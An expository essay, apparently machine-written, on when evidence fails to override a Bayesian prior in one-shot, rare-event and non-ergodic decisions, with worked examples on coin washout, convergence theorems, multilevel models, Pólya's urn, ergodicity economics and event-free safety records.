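# One-Shot, Rare-Event and Non-Ergodic Decisions: When Evidence Never Corrects the Prior

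## How evidence overrides a prior, and what that requires

In Bayesian decision theory, an agent who is unsure what the world is like gives each hypothesis a probability, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and picks the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. The theory leaves the starting probabilities largely up to the agent, which worries critics because two people who reason flawlessly can start with very different ones. The usual reply is that the starting probabilities matter less as evidence accumulates.

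Evidence often corrects a mistaken prior. An insurer who misjudges the accident rate of young drivers, for example, will see the error in its claims within a year or two. But evidence may fail to correct the prior in one-shot, rare-event and non-ergodic decisions. A one-shot choice is one the agent cannot repeat under similar conditions after seeing how it turned out. A rare event may be missing from the entire record. In a non-ergodic process, the long-run averages of one history need not match the averages over all possible histories, so someone who lives through a single history cannot simply read those averages off it. In each case, an agent may have to act on something close to its prior. Judging how close requires knowing how evidence overrides a prior when conditions are favorable.

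### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before the evidence in question arrives. The posterior is the set that results when the agent updates the prior on the evidence by Bayes' rule. With two rival hypotheses, the rule is easiest to follow in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and an agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is fair. A head is 1.2 times as probable under the biased hypothesis (0.6 divided by 0.5), so one head lowers the odds to about 833 to 1. A tail is 0.8 times as probable, so a tail on the next flip raises them to about 1,042 to 1.

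The prior odds enter the calculation once, and each independent toss then multiplies them by another likelihood ratio, so the logarithms of the ratios add. If the coin is biased, heads outnumber tails in the long run, and each toss moves the natural logarithm of the odds towards the truth by about 0.02 on average. The agent starts at 1,000 to one against bias, a deficit of 6.9 on the logarithmic scale, and needs about 340 tosses to reach even odds. Starting at a million to one would only double that to about 690 tosses, because the logarithm of a million is twice the logarithm of 1,000.

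Evidence can correct a prior very slowly or not at all. If the biased coin lands heads 51% of the time instead of 60%, the average gain per toss falls to 0.0002 and the 1,000-to-1 agent needs about 34,500 tosses. If both hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. An agent who assigns a hypothesis a prior probability of exactly zero will keep it at zero whatever the evidence, because zero times any ratio is zero.

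### Washout in a coin

An agent usually considers more than two hypotheses. For a coin of unknown bias, statisticians often use a Beta distribution with parameters a and b as the prior over the chance of heads. This prior has a mean of a/(a + b) and works as though the agent had already seen a heads and b tails. After k heads in n real tosses, the mean becomes (a + k)/(a + b + n).

A pessimist about heads starts with a Beta(2, 8) prior, which has a mean of 0.2, and an optimist starts with a Beta(8, 2) prior, which has a mean of 0.8. Both watch the same coin, and exactly half the tosses come up heads.

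| Tosses | Pessimist's mean | Optimist's mean | Gap | Weight on the prior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.350 | 0.650 | 0.300 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.473 | 0.527 | 0.055 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.497 | 0.503 | 0.006 | 1% |

After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the two means are 502/1,010 and 508/1,010. This is an example of washout, in which the prior's influence shrinks as evidence accumulates, until agents with different priors nearly agree. It happens because each posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency, and the weight on the prior (last column) is 10/(10 + n), which falls towards zero as n grows.

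People who nearly agree in their beliefs may still act differently. Offered an even-money bet of $100 on heads, the optimist still accepts and the pessimist still declines. But each expects the difference between accepting and declining to be worth only about 59 cents, so whichever is wrong loses very little on average. After washout, the remaining disagreements cost little, at least when the stakes are modest.

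Two agents' beliefs can also converge more slowly than their means suggest. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two agents with Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1) priors who watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses their means differ by about 0.01, but the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event in the whole future of the sequence has only fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. A second simulation draws 80 different coins from the first agent's prior. After 2,000 tosses, this largest gap is below 0.30 for only 68% of them. The slowest five coins all land heads less than 0.4% of the time. The second agent began with almost no probability on such coins and needs a great many tosses to raise it. The problem is worse when the event never happens at all in the record.

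### What the convergence theorems prove

Two theorems generalize the coin example. Joseph Doob outlined the first in 1949, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full proof. The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the agent's own prior, that it then generates an endless sequence of independent observations, and that no two hypotheses give the observations the same distribution. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the agent's posterior probability for any neighbourhood of the true hypothesis, however small, approaches 1 as observations accumulate.

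Doob's theorem covers every true hypothesis except those in some set to which the agent's prior gives probability zero, and that set may be enormous. An agent who is certain from the start that a coin lands heads a third of the time satisfies the theorem, but will always be wrong about a coin with any other bias. Miller grants this and replies that a sensible prior does much better. When the unknown is a finite list of numbers, a prior with positive density everywhere leaves out only a set of zero volume. Even then, Doob's theorem alone can't establish that any particular value lies outside the exceptional set. When the unknown is infinitely complex, such as the whole shape of a distribution, the exceptional set can be very large even for a prior that looks well chosen.

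David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the second theorem in 1962. It concerns two agents with different priors who watch the same stream of data. If they agree on which events have probability zero, each is certain that their forecasts of the entire future of the stream will converge. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, say the agents must "agree on what events are possible". They may disagree to any extent about how probable those events are.

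The proof uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two agents assigned in advance to the data seen so far. Under the condition on zero-probability events, this ratio converges to a finite positive number. Once the ratio is close to its limit, the next stretch of data can hardly change it, which is possible only if both agents give that stretch nearly the same probability.

When the condition fails, merging can fail completely. In an example from QuantEcon, one agent is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.30, and another is certain that it is 0.75. Each rules out the long-run frequency that the other expects. Their forecasts for the next toss always differ by 0.45, no matter how many tosses they observe.

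The condition is also stricter than it sounds. An agent with a Beta prior gives probability zero to any exact long-run frequency, such as 0.65. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem therefore does not cover a coin with exactly that bias, even though the two Beta agents do come to agree about it. Proving that they do requires a different result, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem.

When two agents' opinions merge, they come to agree on predictions of the data stream they are both watching. They may still disagree about why the stream looks as it does, and about anything it has no bearing on. QuantEcon uses, for another purpose, an example with two hypotheses about a series of measurements. One is that the series is pure noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other is that a fading signal is added to the noise, so that the mth measurement has mean 2/m. Someone convinced of the noise and someone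 convinced of the signal will end up making the same forecasts, because the signal dies away, but the data will never establish which of them is right. Even if the signal is real, the whole infinite series multiplies the odds in its favour by only about 27, taking the geometric average. An agent who began at 1,000 to 1 against the signal would typically still be at about 37 to 1 against it after the whole series.

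### The conditions for washout

So evidence overrides a prior only if the process is stable, many observations bear on the quantity in question, the data can distinguish the hypotheses, and the learner survives to receive the data.

The stability requirement in Doob's theorem is the assumption that every observation comes from one fixed distribution. Without it, the guarantee can fail. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example of independent observations with differing distributions for which no Doob-type theorem holds. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (Mueller, Akkari and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training automated trading policies, compares two simulated markets in which an investor has to infer an asset's average return from the returns so far. In one market the average stays fixed, and the investor's uncertainty about it shrinks towards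 zero, as Doob's theorem implies. In the other the average drifts, and the uncertainty stays at the same positive level indefinitely, because each new return reduces it by about as much as the drift increases it.

Evidence can only decide between hypotheses that differ in their observable consequences. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) illustrates this with someone who hears the results of a long run of coin tosses and has to work out whether the coin favours heads or tails by two to one, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will settle the bias, but the likelihood ratio between any two denominations is always 1, so even a million tosses leave the agent's opinion about the denomination unchanged. In real cases, two hypotheses more often agree about everything anyone has been able to observe and differ only in conditions that have not yet arisen, which may be the conditions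 the decision is about.

The effective sample size is a better guide to how much evidence an agent has than the raw count of its experiences. It is the number of independent, relevant observations that would carry as much information as the agent's whole experience about the quantity a decision depends on. The fading signal is an extreme case, because its infinitely many measurements together carry only as much information as about 1.6 measurements at the strength of the first.

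Ordinary correlation between observations also weakens the evidence they provide. If every pair among n observations has correlation r, the n observations carry as much information about their common mean as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For 1,000 readings with a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because the instruments share a calibration error, the effective sample size is 9.9. Another million readings from the same instruments would not raise it above 10. In the coin example, the pessimist and the optimist were still at 0.35 and 0.65 after 10 tosses, and 1,000 correlated experiences can leave people about as far apart.

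Relevance matters as much as independence, and it depends on the question. A driver with twenty years on the same commute has a large effective sample size for how long the trip takes but a very small one for how the car handles on black ice. People who appeal to "experience" in general often make the mistake of counting all those thousands of trips as evidence on both questions.

The learner's survival is an unstated condition of the theorems. In Doob's setting and in Blackwell and Dubins's, the data keep arriving whatever the agent does. Actual learners gather much of their data by acting, and some actions prevent them from gathering more. An investor who goes bankrupt on the third trade never sees the later results that would have corrected the mistake.

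Even a learner in no danger may have to choose before enough data has come in, because the theorems describe what happens in the limit, not by any particular date. Suppose an agent puts the odds against some hazard at 1,000 to 1 and would take precautions only if they fell below 10 to 1. If the strongest evidence it could get before the deadline has a likelihood ratio of 20, the odds can fall no further than 50 to 1, and the agent will skip the precautions whatever it learns. Such a choice is prior-bound, meaning that no evidence available before the choice could reverse the decision the prior favors. This can happen even if the agent updates correctly. A choice can stop being prior-bound if the stakes change. The same evidence could change the decision if the harm were grave enough to justify precautions at 100 to 1.

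### Belot's objection

Some philosophers doubt that the convergence theorems count in favour of Bayesianism at all. Belot objects that the theorems make "a certain sort of arrogance" compulsory.

An agent sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is the binary expansion of a rational number, which means judging whether it eventually repeats. Any finite string of digits could continue either way, so it seems reasonable for the agent to be open-minded, in the sense that no finite run of digits would settle the question irrevocably. But then someone could build a sequence that keeps the agent from ever converging. The digits would look repetitive until the agent thought repetition more likely than not, then break the pattern until the agent thought the opposite, and go on like this forever. Belot proves that for an open-minded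 agent such sequences are typical in a topological sense, which means that all the others together form a set that topologists count as negligibly small. Yet the agent must give probability zero to ever meeting one. A Bayesian therefore cannot consider a method the best available and also assign some chance to its failing in the long run.

Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replies that nobody observes an infinite sequence. Infinite sequences are a convenient stand-in for very long finite ones, but they allow distinctions that no finite set of observations could make, however precise. The tormenting sequences depend on such distinctions. Huttegger adds that topology is a theory of closeness and limits, so a topologically large set need not have a large probability. He also argues that no prior can be open-minded about every hypothesis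 at once.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think this misses the best form of the objection, which asks only that modesty be permitted. They would permit it by dropping countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them is true. Without this rule, an agent can assign a positive probability to its own long-run failure. The drawback may be serious, because according to *Deceptive Credences* (2020), the modest probabilities proposed this way allow an agent to converge to certainty in something false.

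Huttegger's reply seems the most useful of these for someone with a decision to make, but it also limits whom the theorems can reassure. If infinite sequences matter only as stand-ins for long finite records, the theorems can reassure only agents who have such records or will live to have them, not an agent with an effective sample size of three. Zaffora Blando draws out a further limit in *Pride and Probability*. The probability 1 in the theorem is the agent's own prior probability, so the agent cannot use the theorem to check its prior from outside.

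### Updating and updateless agents

An updating agent chooses each act to maximize expected utility under its current posterior. An updateless agent follows the policy, a rule from observations to acts, that was best by its prior, and keeps to it even after observations arrive. The claim to be tested is that where washout fails, an updating agent is no less bound to its prior than an updateless one, because an effective sample size close to zero leaves the posterior close to the prior.

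## Unrepeatable choices and non-ergodic processes

An agent can have plenty of data and still have an effective sample size close to zero for the question it faces. Suppose a coffee shop owner with ten years of daily takings, about 3,650 figures, has to decide whether to open a second shop in another town. The figures show very precisely what the first shop earns, but they are much weaker evidence about the second, because its takings will depend on how much shops differ from town to town, and the owner has experience of only one town. If the new lease would use up all the owner's savings, the choice is also one-shot.

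### Many observations of a single case

Statisticians describe such situations with a two-level normal model. On the upper level, each case has its own true value, here a shop's average daily takings, and these values vary around a mean μ with variance τ². On the lower level, the observations of each case vary around its true value with variance σ². *An Objective Prior from a Scoring Rule* (2021) applies such a model to schools, where the upper-level variance measures how much the schools differ.

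Suppose takings at a single shop vary from day to day with a standard deviation σ of $300. After 3,650 days the average is accurate to about $5 (300 divided by the square root of 3,650), so the owner knows the first shop's true value almost perfectly. Now imagine an owner who knows the true values of J shops perfectly and starts with a flat prior on μ, which favours no value of the mean over any other. This owner is still uncertain about a new shop for two reasons. The average of the J known shops may differ from μ, and the variance of that difference is τ²/J. The new shop will also differ from μ, with variance τ². These deviations are independent, so their variances add:

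variance for a new case = τ² + τ²/J = τ² × (1 + 1/J)

The number of days does not appear in the formula. If takings vary from town to town with a τ of $400, an owner with one shop can predict a second shop's takings with a standard deviation of $566. Another century of figures from the first shop would not change that. Figures from nine more shops would lower it to $420, but no number of shops could bring it below $400.

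The formula for correlated observations also gives this result. Takings on different days at one shop share that shop's peculiarities, and with these figures their correlation is 0.64 (τ² divided by τ² + σ²). Ten years of takings from one shop therefore have an effective sample size of only about 1.6 for estimating the average shop's takings. A single day's takings from each of two randomly chosen shops would be better evidence about that average.

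A flat prior on μ also gives the evidence more influence than it would usually have. Suppose the owner began by believing that the average shop takes $1,200 a day, with a standard deviation of $400, the same as τ. If the first shop takes $2,000, the owner's best estimate of μ moves halfway, to $1,600, and stays there however long that shop's record becomes. In the coin example, the weight on the prior mean fell to 1% after 1,000 tosses. Here it is 1/(1 + J), where J is the number of shops, which gives 50% with one shop and 9% with ten.

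So far the owner has known τ. An agent that doesn't know τ can estimate it from the spread of several past cases, but not from a single case. Under a flat prior on μ, a single case gives a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between any two values of τ, as it did between Belot's nickel and dime, so seeing the case doesn't change the agent's beliefs about τ.

The decision to open the second shop can depend on τ. Suppose the owner has a business partner, and both expect the second shop to take $2,000 a day, because the first one does. The second shop needs $1,500 to break even. The owner thinks that shops hardly differ between towns and puts τ at $100, which makes the probability of falling short about 0.02%. The partner puts τ at $1,000 and gets 36%. Both have updated correctly on the same ten years of figures, and more figures from the first shop can't bring them closer. Unless they can see another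 shop's books before signing the lease, their choice is prior-bound. This is true even though the first shop's figures may have greatly changed what they both think a shop can earn, because those figures left their values of τ unchanged.

A few more cases help, though less quickly than one might expect. The table's middle column applies to an agent that knows τ, and the last column shows how well an agent that doesn't know τ can estimate it from the cases.

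| Past cases (J) | Standard deviation for a new case, as a multiple of τ | 95% interval for τ, as a multiple of the standard deviation among the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | none |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 1.02 | 0.80 to 1.3 |

If the agent knows τ, having one case instead of infinitely many raises the standard deviation by only 41%. Not knowing τ is the larger problem. With two cases, the highest value in the range for τ is about seventy times the lowest, and even with five it is nearly five times the lowest.

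Statisticians who fit these models run into the same problem. *Generalized fiducial inference for normal linear mixed models* (2012) reports Andrew Gelman's advice to use a uniform prior on the standard deviation between groups, τ, only when there are at least five groups. With fewer than three, that prior gives an improper posterior, meaning that its total probability is infinite and it is not a probability distribution. With two groups, the likelihood falls only in proportion to 1/τ as τ grows, which is too slow for the total to be finite, so something other than the data has to rule out enormous values of τ.

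*Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) therefore recommends informative priors when groups are few. If earlier research suggests that the standard deviation between groups is near 10, with anything from 5 to 20 plausible, the prior should reflect that instead of being the very vague one that software often supplies. The analyst should also check whether the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors. This is sensible advice, but the earlier research consists of other cases, so following it amounts to increasing J, the number of groups. An analyst with no such research can still repeat the calculation with different priors, which will show how much the answer depends on the prior but not which prior to use.

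### Which cases count

The owner might object that there are plenty of other cases. Other people run coffee shops, some of them in the town the owner has in mind, and many more run restaurants or have started other businesses. An agent who wants to know J has to decide which of these past cases are similar enough to the new one to supply its probability. Philosophers call the chosen set of cases a reference class, and the problem of choosing it the reference class problem.

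Suppose a surgeon has performed an operation 2,000 times and 40 patients have died. The next patient is 84 and has a heart condition. Of the 25 earlier patients over 80, three died. Two of those 25 had the same heart condition, and both survived. The new patient belongs to all three groups, whose death rates are 2%, 12% and zero. Each narrower group resembles the patient more closely but contains fewer people, and a group narrow enough to match the patient in every respect contains nobody else.

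The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem arises on any interpretation of probability that could guide someone's beliefs, not only when probabilities are defined as frequencies. A Bayesian can avoid it by simply stating a number, but only without any justification for it.

In the two-level model, the same choice is a trade between J and τ. Suppose the owner has figures for two coffee shops in similar towns, with a τ of $400, and for 1,000 food businesses of every kind, with a τ of $900. The standard deviation for a new shop is $490 using the coffee shops and $900 using the food businesses, so the coffee shops would give the better forecast if their τ were known. But two shops are far too few to estimate it, while the records of 1,000 businesses are enough to estimate the $900. By using a wide class, the agent accepts a larger spread in order to be able to measure it.

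One could add a third level to the model, on which kinds of business vary around an overall mean, and use it to calculate how much a bakery should count towards a forecast for a coffee shop. This often works well, but it requires a prior on how much the kinds differ, and the number of kinds now takes the place of J.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that the problem is more tractable for someone who makes many predictions at once. They accept that finite data can only establish averages over groups, and that the choice of groups can change the estimates dramatically. But they argue that purely statistical tools can keep the problem small across a large population, though they cannot settle the probability for one individual. For example, if two hospital models disagree about thousands of patients, the hospital can count how many of those patients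 die. At least one model will turn out to be wrong about that group, and the hospital can correct it. The coffee shop owner and the partner disagree about one shop, so they have no such group to count.

Data can still reject some reference classes. If shops near universities have always done better than shops elsewhere, nobody should pool the two groups without adjustment. But the records cannot show the effect of a feature that the new case has and every old case lacks. An agent who includes the old cases anyway is assuming that the feature makes little difference, and that assumption is part of the prior. It matters most when the new case has many such features, as advanced AI does compared with earlier technologies.

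### One run of an urn

In a non-ergodic process, an agent's whole history is a single case, however long it lasts. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) define a quantity as ergodic if its expected value stays constant over time and its average along one history converges to that value with probability 1. Tosses of a fair coin meet both conditions, since the expected proportion of heads is one half at every toss and anyone who keeps tossing will find a proportion close to one half.

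In an urn scheme named after the mathematician George Pólya, drawing one colour early makes that colour more likely later. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two reds and one black, so the chance of red on the second draw is two thirds.

The chance of drawing red, red, black in that order is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The chance of black, red, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, also 1/12. The probability of a sequence depends only on how many reds it contains, and every count of reds is equally probable. After 100 draws, the chance of having drawn no reds is 1/101, and so is the chance of 50 reds or of 100. As the draws continue, the fraction of red settles to a limit, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

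Suppose 700 of the first 1,000 draws are red. The urn then holds 1,002 balls and adding one more barely changes the fraction of red, so the limit lies between about 0.67 and 0.73 with 95% probability. An observer who keeps watching can estimate the limit as precisely as they like. The average fraction of red over all possible runs is one half, but the observer can't learn that from this run, because its fraction will stay near 0.7.

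Suppose the observer sees the colours drawn but doesn't know whether the urn started with one ball of each colour or ten of each. With ten of each, early luck matters less and the limits of different runs cluster around one half. If the observer watches forever and the limit is 0.7, the whole sequence multiplies the odds in favour of one ball of each colour by only 1.36. Even if the urn did start with one ball of each colour, there is an even chance that an endless run will multiply those odds by less than 3.8. To learn more about the starting balls, the observer has to restart the urn.

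A single draw can sometimes be strong evidence, though. Had the limit been 0.95, the same calculation would have multiplied the odds by nearly 900,000, because an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour hardly ever ends up near 0.95. Both hypotheses about the urn put the average over runs at one half, so the observer can tell whether a run is surprisingly far from it. The coffee shop owner, with a flat prior on μ, had no such reference point for judging whether the first shop was unusual. One case can refute a hypothesis under which it was almost impossible, but it rarely helps to choose between hypotheses under which it was unsurprising.

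The urn illustrates a general result, the ergodic decomposition. Informally, every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones. A process is stationary if its probabilities stay the same when the clock starts earlier or later. It is as if a lottery picked one ergodic process at the start and all of history followed it. An agent who observes a long enough history can learn which process was picked, but has only that one draw from which to estimate the lottery's odds. In the urn's case, the draws behave exactly as if the lottery had picked a coin with some fixed bias, with every bias equally probable, and someone had then tossed that coin forever.

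This also explains why washout succeeded for the pessimist and the optimist about the coin. The pessimist's Beta(2, 8) prior gives each sequence of tosses the same probability as the matching sequence of draws from an urn that starts with two red balls and eight black ones, with red standing for heads. From the pessimist's point of view, the tosses were a non-ergodic process and the coin was a single draw. The non-ergodicity did no harm because both wanted to know about this particular coin. If they had wanted to know what sort of coins the mint produces, they would still have disagreed widely after a thousand tosses of this one.

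How much we can learn from a single history depends on the question, as it did with the driver's years of commuting. Eyes have evolved independently many times on Earth, so biologists can say something about the conditions under which eyes tend to evolve. But all known life descends from a common ancestor and uses nearly the same genetic code, so despite billions of years and millions of species, biologists have only one case from which to judge what code life on another planet would use.

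A non-ergodic history therefore hinders learning when the decision depends on what other histories would have been like. An agent might need to know whether a success was typical before trying to reproduce it elsewhere, or whether a long peace was the normal result of a policy or a lucky run. If the agent only needs to predict the history it is in, and the process doesn't drift, watching for longer will usually be enough.

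### A gamble with known odds

"Non-ergodic" has another common use, in a debate about how people should evaluate risks. Peters describes the standard example in *The infamous coin toss*. A player starts with $100 and tosses a fair coin. Heads increases their wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. After one toss, half of a large crowd of players have $150 and half have $60, so the average is $105. The average keeps growing by 5% with each toss.

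A typical player still loses money. One head and one tail turn $100 into $150 and then $90, a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% a round. The table shows what happens if everyone plays 100 rounds and stakes everything each time.

| After 100 rounds, starting from $100 | |
|---|---|
| Average wealth over all possible histories | about $13,150 |
| Wealth of the median player | about $0.52 |
| Players with more than they started with | 14% |
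| Players with at least the average | 1% |

The average is high because a very few players become enormously rich. Wealth is non-ergodic here, since one player's long-run experience differs from the average over all players.

Peters and Gell-Mann trace the difference to how the gamble repeats. If the player instead gained $50 or lost $40 each round, regardless of wealth, the changes would add up, and one player's average gain over time would approach the expected $5 a round. When the changes multiply, the average change in the logarithm of wealth approaches its expected value instead. Peters and Gell-Mann propose that people should maximize the growth of their wealth over time. They criticize a textbook that tells readers to repeat any game with a favourable expected value and claims that their money is bound to increase eventually. That advice is wrong for the original coin, where the changes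 multiply.

The player in the example knows that the coin is fair and can calculate the probability of every possible history before the first toss, so no evidence is missing. Two people could agree on all those probabilities and still disagree about whether to play. By contrast, the observer who didn't know the starting balls in Pólya's urn didn't know the probabilities either.

Suppose the player doesn't know whether the coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, a bias large enough to make typical wealth grow. The tosses are still independent, so a player who wrongly thinks the coin is probably biased will discover the mistake after a few hundred tosses, much as in the earlier coin example. The player would be wise to watch those tosses without betting, because a typical player who staked everything on each one would finish with far less than a cent. Wealth can thus be non-ergodic while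 evidence about the odds accumulates normally. Ruin that cuts off the evidence is a separate problem, which this gamble doesn't create for anyone who can watch without betting.

### The dispute over ergodicity economics

Peters and others have developed the growth criterion into a programme called ergodicity economics, which they present as a correction to expected utility theory. They say the theory assumes, without argument, that averages over possible outcomes reflect what happens to a person over time. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that the theory makes no such assumption. It ranks probability distributions by their expected utility, even when a single person makes the choice only once, and there may be no outcome with exactly that utility. The best-known justifications of the theory, by Frank Ramsey, by John von Neumann and Oskar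 Morgenstern, and by Leonard Savage, don't appeal to averages over people or over time. Doctor and colleagues argue that the growth criterion is the one that needs an assumption about ergodicity, if either theory does.

Expected utility theory doesn't require anyone to accept the coin gamble either. The economist Roger Farmer observes in *The Peters Paradox* that someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth will refuse it. A head raises the logarithm of wealth by 0.405 and a tail lowers it by 0.511, so the expected change is negative even for a single toss. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, agree about the mathematics and make it part of their theory. A person who maximizes growth acts like someone with logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiply, and like someone who cares only about expected money when they add. In expected utility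 theory the logarithm describes a person's attitude to money, whereas Peters and Adamou derive it from the way wealth changes.

Doctor and colleagues also give a counterexample to the growth criterion. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that run for three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise multiplies it by 10 to the power of −200,000. B gives a better than 99.9% chance of ending up with $10 million. But on average B shrinks wealth by about 19 powers of ten a round, and A by only 3, so A is better by the growth criterion even though virtually everyone would choose B.

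Doctor and colleagues point out that one can build such an example for any finite number of rounds, so a defender of the growth criterion gains little by objecting that three rounds are too few for a criterion based on the long run. In this example, a person who kept going for a million rounds would probably have more left under A, but neither process would leave anything worth having. The example counts equally against giving everyone a logarithmic utility function, since such a function assigns vastly lower utility to the tiny remainder in B's bad outcome than to A's thousandth of a cent. Expected utility theorists can replace the logarithm with a function that has a lower limit. Peters and Gell-Mann can do so less easily, because they argue that the usual case for such limits is mistaken.

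Doctor and colleagues discuss an early version of an experimental study by David Meder and others, in which participants received about $150 at the start of each of two treatments and made 312 choices between fifty-fifty gambles. The gambles added or subtracted money in one treatment and multiplied what the participant had in the other. At the end of each treatment, the experimenters carried out ten randomly chosen gambles and paid the result. Participants were more cautious when the gambles multiplied their money, as the growth criterion roughly predicts and a single fixed utility function does not.

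Doctor and colleagues think the analysis treated each choice as if the participant would receive its outcome immediately, when only the final sum counted. They add that long chains of multiplication are hard to work out and that people tend to be more cautious when they can't work out the odds, which would produce the same pattern without any concern for growth. Even a flawless refutation of expected utility theory as a description of behaviour would not surprise economists, who have known of several since the 1950s.

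Peters answered in the same journal with *Reply to: Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020). Peters and Gell-Mann had already argued that almost no gamble stands alone, because the result affects what a person can do next: someone who loses a house on a bet cannot bet it again. They concede that their methods provide "little insight" into a true one-shot gamble, such as a coin toss after which the player will die.

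Two other critics, Matthew Ford and John Kay, argued that the growth criterion works only where no measurable uncertainty remains, because every player's growth rate is the same over an infinite time. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) gave a longer defence in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*. They answered that uncertainty is large where their model operates, and that the model has made successful predictions in the laboratory that differ from those of expected utility theory. Ford and Kay maintain in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that their main criticism "remains unanswered".

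The coin gamble supports Hulme and colleagues about the uncertainty. After 100 rounds one player in seven is still ahead, and it takes about 300 rounds before 98% of players have lost money. But this also weakens the case for growth as a universal criterion, because what happens with probability 1 in the infinite long run doesn't settle what a person should want if their horizon is short enough for luck to matter. Doctor and colleagues seem right that a person can rank risky options without imagining endless repetition, and expected utility theory already accounts for losing a house if the person counts the opportunities lost with it. Peters's arithmetic is still a useful warning to anyone who hears that a gamble returns 5% a round on average and expects to earn that. Observing more coin tosses would not show whether a single play calls for a different decision rule from a long series, because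 that is a question about values and rules of choice.

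## Rare events and event-free records

An agent can watch a stable process thousands of times and still learn little about the event it most needs to understand, because that event has never happened. Suppose a factory runs a new chemical process in batches, each with the same small, independent chance p of an explosion, and a thousand batches have run without one. Unlike the coffee shop owner's ten years of takings, these observations are independent and relevant. How much they reveal about p depends on how many explosions the factory should have expected under each hypothesis about p.

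The chance that n batches all pass without an explosion is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is close to e^(−np), where np is the expected number of explosions. Over 1,000 batches, if p is 1 in 100, the expected number is ten and the chance of none is 0.004%. If p is 1 in 10,000, the expected number is 0.1 and the chance of none is 90%. If p is 1 in a million, the chance of none is 99.9%. A thousand uneventful batches therefore nearly rule out a risk of 1 in 100, but they favour 1 in a million over 1 in 10,000 by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The factory would need about 30,000 uneventful batches to raise that ratio to 20.

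### The rule of three

After n event-free trials, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of no events in n trials, equal to 0.05, whose natural logarithm is about −3. If p were above the bound, an event-free record would have had less than a 5% chance. For the factory's thousand batches the bound is 0.3%, and lowering it to one in a million would take three million event-free batches.

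The rule uses no prior, so it does not establish a 95% probability that p lies below 3/n. A prior spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives almost the same bound, but other priors can give very different ones. The rule also assumes that any explosion would have been recorded, which fails when only survivors keep records. It does not use near misses.

### One clean record and three priors

Three inspectors assess the factory. The cautious inspector has a Beta(1, 99) prior, which is equivalent to having seen one explosion in 100 batches. The confident inspector has a Beta(1, 9999) prior, equivalent to one explosion in 10,000. The divided inspector has a Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior, with the same 1% mean as the cautious inspector's. The table shows each inspector's mean estimate of p as batches pass without an explosion.

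| Event-free batches | Cautious: Beta(1, 99) | Confident: Beta(1, 9999) | Divided: Beta(0.01, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,100 | 1 in 10,100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 100,100 |
| 9,800 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 19,800 | 1 in 980,100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,100 | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 10,000,100 |

The cautious and confident inspectors' estimates start 100-fold apart. They are still tenfold apart after 1,000 clean batches and come within a factor of two only after 9,800, so the difference between the priors washes out slowly. The cautious and divided inspectors start with the same estimate but diverge. After 1,000 clean batches their estimates differ by a factor of 91, and the factor approaches 100 as the clean record grows.

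The two inspectors' estimates diverge because the same 1% stands for different beliefs. The cautious inspector thinks p is probably around 1%. The divided inspector thinks the process is either almost perfectly safe or badly flawed, with an 87% probability that p is below one in a million and a 0.7% probability that it is above one half. Nearly all of the divided inspector's 1% comes from the chance of a bad flaw, which a few good batches make much less likely. One good batch halves the divided inspector's estimate, but it takes a hundred to halve the cautious inspector's.

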